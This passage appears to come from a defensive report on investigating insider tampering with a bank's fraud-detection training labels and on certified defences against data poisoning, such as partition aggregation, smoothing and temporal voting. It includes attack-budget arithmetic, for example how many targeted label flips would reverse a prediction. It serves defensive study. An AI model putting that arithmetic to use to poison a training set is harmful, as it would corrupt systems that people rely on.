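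Ordinary logs have helped identify people, as login records did in the ByteDance case. The evidence for signed datasets is still limited to demonstrations. Ali and Cassioli altered synthetic files themselves, and Dahme's program stopped when given a label file that Dahme had poisoned. Neither test involved a real insider with permission to sign.

### The order of an investigation

When the bank's fraud share falls from 2% to 1.5%, the investigator should first copy the data and logs to a place the fraud team cannot access. The investigator can then run five checks, in an order that narrows down the records before anyone examines a colleague's conduct.

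The investigator compares the current dataset with the oldest trustworthy version and with the bank's payment ledger. If 508 payments are missing and nearly all were frauds, somebody or some program removed them. If 500 labels changed, the investigator has a list of records to check. If nothing changed, the comparison rules out tampering after the older version was made, but the labels could have been wrong from the start.

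Reviewers then relabel the changed records, mixed with unchanged ones so that they don't know which are under suspicion. If they label most of the 500 payments legitimate, the changes were probably honest corrections. If they label most of them fraudulent, the changed labels are wrong, though the cause might be carelessness or a confusing rule rather than manipulation. Reviewers should apply both the old and the new labelling guides, because a disagreement that disappears under the new guide suggests that the definition changed.

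Fox News reports that federal prosecutors in Washington reviewed nearly 6,000 police reports, interviewed more than 50 witnesses and concluded that a significant number of reports were misclassified in a way that made crime look lower. Results can differ by class. House Oversight Democrats' *Exposing the False Claims Justifying the Trump Administration's Attacks* (2025), a partisan report that disputes the allegations, cites a leaked draft of the prosecutors' findings on one alleged kind of downgrading, in which assaults with a dangerous weapon were said to be hidden in two other categories. In the draft, prosecutors identified only ten cases in those categories that should have been labelled as assaults with a dangerous weapon. This weakens the claim about assaults but has no bearing on the 360 thefts.

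An investigator can test whether each class still looks the same. If the remaining frauds resemble the old ones, that rules out little, because random tampering also leaves them looking the same. If one kind of fraud has vanished, the investigator knows which shops or districts to examine, although thieves may have changed their methods.

**The claimed cause can be checked elsewhere.** A real fall in fraud should also appear in customer complaints, refunds and other banks' figures. The source must be independent of the labels and measure the same thing. House Oversight Democrats cite emergency-room visits for gunshot injuries, gunshot sensors and FBI data as evidence that crime in Washington really fell. The hospital and sensor data are independent of police classifications, but they are weak evidence about theft. The FBI data are less independent than they seem, because the police department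 supplies most of them.

An independent source can also reveal missing records. The inspector general recommended comparing emergency calls with police reports, citing a supervisor who had asked a dispatcher to log three calls as one event. The calls turned out to be about three separate burglaries. The department declined to add these comparisons to its new review process, arguing that call operators are not trained to classify crimes and that differences are to be expected. That is a fair objection to comparing offence labels, but not to checking whether each call led to a report.

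Evidence of a real decline in fraud doesn't rule out manipulation. The true fraud rate could fall from 2% to 1.8% while an insider relabels enough cases to bring the recorded rate down to 1.5%.

**Investigators can check whether the changes cluster by account or time.** If ten analysts with similar work made 500 changes between them, each should have made about 50, with a standard deviation of about 7. An analyst who made 150 should be asked why. The reason may be innocent, such as responsibility for corrections or for an unusual type of case. If every analyst's changes began on the day a new labelling guide took effect, the guide is a more likely cause than manipulation. Hundreds of changes within a few seconds suggest a script, which the investigator can read.

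This check comes last because reviewers who already suspect someone may judge that person's labels more harshly. It can connect wrong labels to an account, but establishing intent takes other evidence, such as messages, an admission or a clear benefit to the person. An innocent explanation may be hard to rule out. For example, a lawyer for one of the Washington officers said revising police reports was common practice, according to Straight Arrow News' *Top DC police brass on leave after crime stat controversy*. The investigator can test such a claim by relabelling a random sample of other officers' revisions and checking whether those revisions lowered the seriousness of the offence as often as this officer's did.

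## Training methods that limit the damage whatever the cause

An investigation can take months, and the bank has to classify payments in the meantime. It can keep using its model if the model would give the same answers with or without the disputed changes. For example, if a prediction would stay the same whichever 40 training records were altered, the bank can rely on it while investigators examine 40 suspicious edits, whether they turn out to be an attack, carelessness or honest corrections.

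### Following honest change and resisting attacks

Honest and malicious changes in training data call for opposite responses. The model should quickly learn a new trick that thieves adopt, but it should ignore records that an insider has planted. A training method that resists all change will adapt slowly to the new trick, and one that corrects for every shift in class shares will also adjust to shifts an insider caused by deleting records.

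Training on data from a longer period dilutes a recent attack, but the older data can lower or raise accuracy even when nobody is attacking. In *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, Wang and Feizi (2023) measured this effect by training classifiers to predict which section of HuffPost had published a headline, using either the latest month of headlines or a longer period. The table gives accuracy on the following month's headlines.

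| Section | Trained on 1 month | Trained on 3 months | Trained on 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 41 sections | 54.1% | 53.8% | 53.2% |
| World News | 59.0% | 46.6% | 25.6% |
| Politics | 62.1% | 57.5% | 54.0% |
| Travel | 52.3% | 56.7% | 62.3% |
| College | 42.3% | 49.3% | 57.3% |

Overall accuracy barely changed, but it fell 33 points on World News and rose 15 on College. Wang and Feizi explain that some sections changed quickly, while others benefited from more examples. Most sections appeared in only some of the months, so HuffPost's changes to its own categories may account for part of the loss. Fraud is a hard case because it probably changes quickly and is also rare enough that a model needs the old examples.

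### Splitting the data and taking a vote

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, limit how much any one record can affect a prediction. Their method has three steps:

1. A hash function assigns each record to one of k parts, using only the record itself. Adding or deleting one record therefore never moves another.
2. The team trains a separate model on each part, with fixed random seeds so that the same data always produce the same model.
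3. All k models classify each new case, and the class with the most votes wins.

An added or deleted record changes only one part, so it can change at most one vote. Changing one vote can reduce the winner's lead by two, because the winner loses a vote and the runner-up may gain it. If the winner has n₁ votes and the runner-up n₂, the result cannot change as long as

records added or deleted ≤ (n₁ − n₂) / 2

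Each prediction is guaranteed to withstand a number of additions and deletions equal to half the lead, rounded down, after subtracting one vote from the lead if a tie would go to the runner-up. This guarantee is called a certificate. Suppose 170 of the bank's 250 models classify a payment as fraud and 80 as legitimate. The lead is 90, so 44 additions and deletions cannot change the answer. The general method counts a relabelled record as one deletion and one addition, so the guarantee covers only 22 relabelled records.

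The certificate holds even if the insider knows the hash function and every model, as long as the insider cannot edit the training code. A detector may fail once the insider knows its threshold. The bank can also compute the certificate on a batch that somebody may already have altered. If that batch differs from the clean one by at most 44 additions and deletions, training on the clean batch would have given the same answer, though that answer could still be wrong.

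The same arithmetic also limits what the models can learn from honest data. If 170 of the 250 models classify a new kind of fraud as legitimate, 44 genuine examples of it cannot change the result.

### The cost for a minority class

Dividing 100,000 payments into 250 parts leaves 400 in each, including an average of only eight frauds. By chance, about ten parts would have three or fewer. With 250 parts, the certificate can cover at most 125 additions and deletions, even when the vote is unanimous. Covering 500 deletions would take at least 1,000 parts, which would average two frauds each, and about 135 would have none. Each part would still have about 98 legitimate payments, so the shortage of examples would mainly affect fraud, the class that the insider is attacking.

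Levine and Feizi's 2020 results show how much this can reduce accuracy. The second column is calculated from the size of each dataset, and the last gives the number of additions and deletions at which half of the test images were still both correctly classified and certified.

| Dataset and number of parts | Images per class in each part | Accuracy | Changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, 1,200 | 5 | 95.9% | 448 |
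| MNIST digits, 3,000 | 2 | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10, 50 | 100 | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10, 250 | 20 | 55.7% | 5 |
| German traffic signs, 50 | 18 | 89.2% | 20 |
| German traffic signs, 100 | 9 | 55.9% | 4 |

Handwritten digits are so easy to classify that models trained on a few examples of each can still produce an accurate vote. Traffic signs are harder, and accuracy dropped by 33 points when the number of images per class fell from about 18 to nine, close to the bank's eight frauds. The comparison with the bank is loose because the traffic-sign models had to distinguish 43 classes.

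A better voting scheme may not help much. Wang and colleagues conjecture that if a learner needs n clean records to make accurate predictions, a dataset of N records can tolerate only about N/n poisoned ones. If they are right, partitioning with the most data-efficient learner is within a constant factor of the best possible defence. As a rough limit for the bank, if a model needs 40 frauds to recognise fraud reliably, 2,000 frauds are enough for 50 parts, and a vote among 50 models can tolerate at most 25 changes.

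### Certificates for wrong labels

Stronger guarantees are possible if the insider can change labels but not descriptions. In a second method from Levine and Feizi, every model learns from all the descriptions but uses only the labels in its own part. With 1,000 parts, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 89.0%, and half of the test images were guaranteed to be classified correctly even with 392 flipped labels. Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026) still cite this result in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* as an example of what partitioning achieves on images.

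The method may not withstand the bank's 500 relabelled payments, even though they are only 0.5% of its labels and the 392 flips are 0.8% of all the labels in CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 images in each class, so 392 flips are less than 8% of one class, while the bank's insider relabelled a quarter of the frauds. Splitting the bank's data into 1,000 parts would also leave each model with only about two fraud labels.

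This method does not protect against deletion. It sorts the records and assigns them to the parts in turn, so deleting one record moves every later record to a different part.

Gosch and colleagues studied the shortage of labels in networks of scientific papers linked by citations. When they divided the labels of one such network into 80 parts, each part had about ten labels for seven classes. Accuracy fell to about 40%, compared with 78.8% for a single model trained on everything. For each part, they then spread the labels to linked papers, trained a model, and used that model's most confident predictions as extra labels. This raised accuracy to between 70% and 80%.

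The method depends on linked items usually belonging to the same class, which might be true of payments from one stolen card. The bank would need to watch the class shares, though, because the method usually adds 50 labels to each class, whatever its size. In one of the bank's parts, frauds would rise from 8 of 400 labels (2%) to 58 of 500 (nearly 12%).

### Adding noise to the labels

Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, avoid splitting the data. Imagine flipping every training label with probability q, training a model on the result, and repeating this many times. The final answer is the class that most of these models predict. If an insider changes a few labels before the random flipping, the noisy datasets will have nearly the same distribution as before, so a large majority cannot disappear. For two classes,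 if a share p of the models agree, the answer is safe against r flipped labels as long as

r ≤ log(4p(1 − p)) / (2(1 − 2q) log(q / (1 − q)))

If 99% of the models agree, the guarantee covers 19 flips when q is 40% and none when q is 10%. More noise therefore gives a better guarantee for the same majority, but makes a large majority harder to reach.

The noise itself is a problem for a minority class. If the bank flips 10% of labels, 9,800 legitimate payments gain a fraud label and 200 frauds lose theirs. Only 1,800 of the 11,600 payments then labelled fraud are real. A common and distinctive kind of fraud would still stand out, but a kind with few examples probably would not.

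Rosenfeld and colleagues used a linear classifier, for which they could calculate a bound on the majority directly, without training thousands of models. On a set of 1,800 dog and fish pictures, an attacker could change more than 99% of an undefended model's answers with at most 23 label flips per test picture. The smoothed classifier was correct and certified against 23 flips on 81.3% of the pictures. On CIFAR-10, the method certified half of the test images against 175 flips, well short of the 392 that partitioning achieved later that year. Smoothing reduced accuracy moderately in distinguishing handwritten 1s from 7s, from 99.1% for an undefended model to 94.5%.

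### Current certificates and how pessimistic they are

A certificate is a lower bound on a model's resistance to poisoning, and the real resistance may be much greater. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) gives an example from MNIST. An improved partitioning method with 1,200 parts could not certify any test images against poisoning of 1% of the data. Yet the best attack known at the time, with 3% poison, only reduced an ordinary model's accuracy from over 99% to about 90%.

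The certificate is pessimistic largely because it is computed as if one altered record were enough to change a model's vote. If the bank's insider relabels 500 frauds at random, each of the 250 parts has about six correctly labelled frauds and two mislabelled ones. Many of the models might still vote correctly, although the certificate no longer applies.

Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, replace this assumption with a calculation. They work out how many flips it takes to change each model's vote, then find the cheapest combination that changes the result. In the simplest case, the classifier adds up the labels of all the training records, weighted by their similarity to the new case:

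prediction = sign of Σ yᵢ Q(x, xᵢ)

Here yᵢ is +1 for fraud and −1 for legitimate, and Q measures similarity. The burst pattern from earlier has 200 frauds and 98 legitimate payments. If payments with the pattern are equally similar to each other and unlike all others, the sum is 102. Each relabelled fraud lowers it by two, so reversing the prediction takes at least 52 wrong labels. An insider who targeted the pattern would need only those 52 edits, whereas relabelling 500 frauds at random would affect about 50 with this pattern, just too few to reverse the prediction.

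With this more exact accounting, splitting the data often weakened the guarantee. On CIFAR-10, Mohgaonkar and colleagues certified a median of 219 label flips with ten parts and 173 with 1,000. On MNIST, they certified 356 with 12 parts and 82 with 1,200. A single model trained on all of CIFAR-10 still had some images certified against 1,000 flips, or 2% of the labels. This is encouraging for minority classes, since a model trained on all the data can learn from all 2,000 frauds.

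The certificates are exact only for infinitely wide neural networks, which real networks approximate. The medians cover only test images that the model classified correctly, so the 219 flips are not directly comparable with the earlier 392, which was calculated with errors treated as failures. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) proposes exact guarantees for unmodified training. The method may not scale to large datasets, since Mohgaonkar and colleagues describe an earlier method based on mixed-integer programming as practical only for a few hundred training records. *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks* (2025) trains a classifier against a simulated attacker who poisons the labels, and reports good results in experiments.

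Most of these figures are also calculated as if the attacker could choose a new set of edits for each test case, but an insider makes only one set, which affects all payments. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) includes a certificate for the minimum share of test cases that remain correct when the attacker has one budget for all of them.

### Limiting how long an attacker acts

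An insider with a script can alter thousands of records, so a limit on the number of altered records suits this attacker poorly. Wang and Feizi limit the attacker's time instead. Each record has a birth date, the date it became available for collection. An attack's earliness is the time from the earliest birth date among its altered records to the end of data collection, and its duration is the time from that earliest birth date to the latest one. Within that time, the attacker may add or delete any number of records.

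Their defence, temporal aggregation, trains a new model in every period and lets the latest k models vote. Suppose each model uses one month of data. An attack that began at most τ months ago can have affected only the τ newest models, so the answer is safe if

older votes for the winner ≥ older votes for the runner-up + τ

with one extra vote needed if a tie would go to the runner-up. For example, suppose that the bank uses 24 monthly models and an attack began eight months ago. If 13 of the 16 older models classify a payment as fraud and three as legitimate, the answer stands even if the insider controls all eight newer votes. A similar rule covers attacks of limited duration. If each model trains on n months of data, an attack lasting τ months can affect at most τ + n − 1 models.

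With 24 monthly models, Wang and Feizi could guarantee the correct section for a sizable share of headlines against attacks that began up to 8–11 months earlier, or lasted up to 6–9 months. They report little loss of accuracy. The method also suits a minority class better than hashing does. If the bank receives 100,000 payments a month, each model is trained on about 2,000 frauds instead of eight.

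Majority voting delays the bank's response to new kinds of fraud. If all 24 models classify a new kind of fraud as legitimate, 13 new models must learn to recognise it before the majority changes, which takes 13 months. The bank could adapt faster by using fewer models, but the guarantee would then cover a shorter attack.

This threat model suits a contractor who had access for six months, but not an analyst who has relabelled frauds for three years, because the analyst could have affected all 24 models. The guarantee also assumes that an attacker cannot alter records created before the attack began. An insider violates this assumption by editing last year's labels, deleting old records or changing their dates.

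The bank could close part of this gap by training each month's model promptly and storing it where the fraud team cannot replace it. Editing March's records in June would then have no effect on the March model. This would not correct labels that were already wrong in March.

### Training for the worst class mix

If only the class shares are in doubt, the bank can train for a range of shares. Zhang and colleagues, whose adversary chooses the class shares but leaves each class looking the same, use distributionally robust optimisation. The model minimises its loss under the worst shares within a chosen distance of the recorded ones:

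minimise over models: max Σ π(y) L(y), subject to KL(π, p) ≤ r

Here L(y) is the model's average loss on class y, p the recorded shares, π the adversary's shares, and r the radius. Training alternates between giving more weight to classes with high loss and improving the model under the new weights.

If the recorded fraud share is 1.5% and r is 0.1, the value that worked best for Zhang and colleagues, the adversary can choose any fraud share from zero to nearly 10% under the usual definition of the divergence. The range is centred on a figure that the insider may have manipulated, but the true share of 2% is still well within it, because the divergence between 2% and 1.5% is only about 0.0008.

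The drawback is that training guards against a much larger change than the one that occurred. If fraud is the harder class, training will use a fraud share of nearly 10%, which gives each fraud about seven times the weight of a legitimate payment. The model will catch more fraud but raise more false alarms. It will also be more sensitive to the insider's edits, as the models with fairness rules were in the COMPAS experiments.

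Zhang and colleagues tested their method on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, starting from a model whose error averaged about 24% but reached 80% on some classes. The method lowered the error under the worst class mix by about 2.5 percentage points on validation images and about 8 on training images. Training became unstable when the method was set to guard against larger shifts in the class mix.

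### Setting class weights from outside

With an independent estimate of the true fraud share, the bank need not prepare for such a wide range. It can instead multiply the loss on each record by the estimated share of that record's class divided by the recorded share. If the estimated fraud share is 2% and the recorded share is 1.5%, each fraud gets a weight of 1.33 and each legitimate payment a weight of 0.995.

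Random deletion changes the class shares from p(y) to q(y) but leaves p(x|y) alone, so the weights reverse it exactly:

(p(y) / q(y)) × q(y) p(x|y) = p(y) p(x|y)

They do not undo relabelling, because the relabelled frauds still count as legitimate. The table shows the share of payments labelled as fraud for each of two kinds of payment.

| What happened | Burst pattern | A kind that is always fraud |
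|---|---|---|
| Original data | 67% | 100% |
| Random deletion | 60% | 100% |
| Random deletion, after weighting | 67% | 100% |
| Random relabelling | 50% | 75% |
| Random relabelling, after weighting | 58% | 80% |

The bank doesn't need to know whether fraud declined or somebody deleted records. If fraud really fell to 1.5%, the outside estimate will also be 1.5%, and the weights will be 1. This is the only case here where the bank can use the same procedure to follow an honest change and resist a malicious one. However, the weights cannot restore what the model would have learned from the 508 missing frauds.

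The estimate must come from data the insider cannot edit, such as a trusted reference sample of incoming payments. If the true fraud share is 2%, a sample of 5,000 would give an estimate between about 1.6% and 2.4%, so the weight on fraud could range from 1.07 to 1.6.

Large fixed weights can also harm training. When Zhang and colleagues fixed the weights in advance at an extreme class mix, the model did significantly worse on easy classes. They suggest this was because the model had to handle difficult patterns from the start. A weight of 1.33 is much milder than the ones they used.

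Weighting is least useful when the insider targets particular frauds. If the insider relabels every fraud from one district, or deletes every fraud from one shop, the weights only increase the influence of the cases still labeled as fraud.
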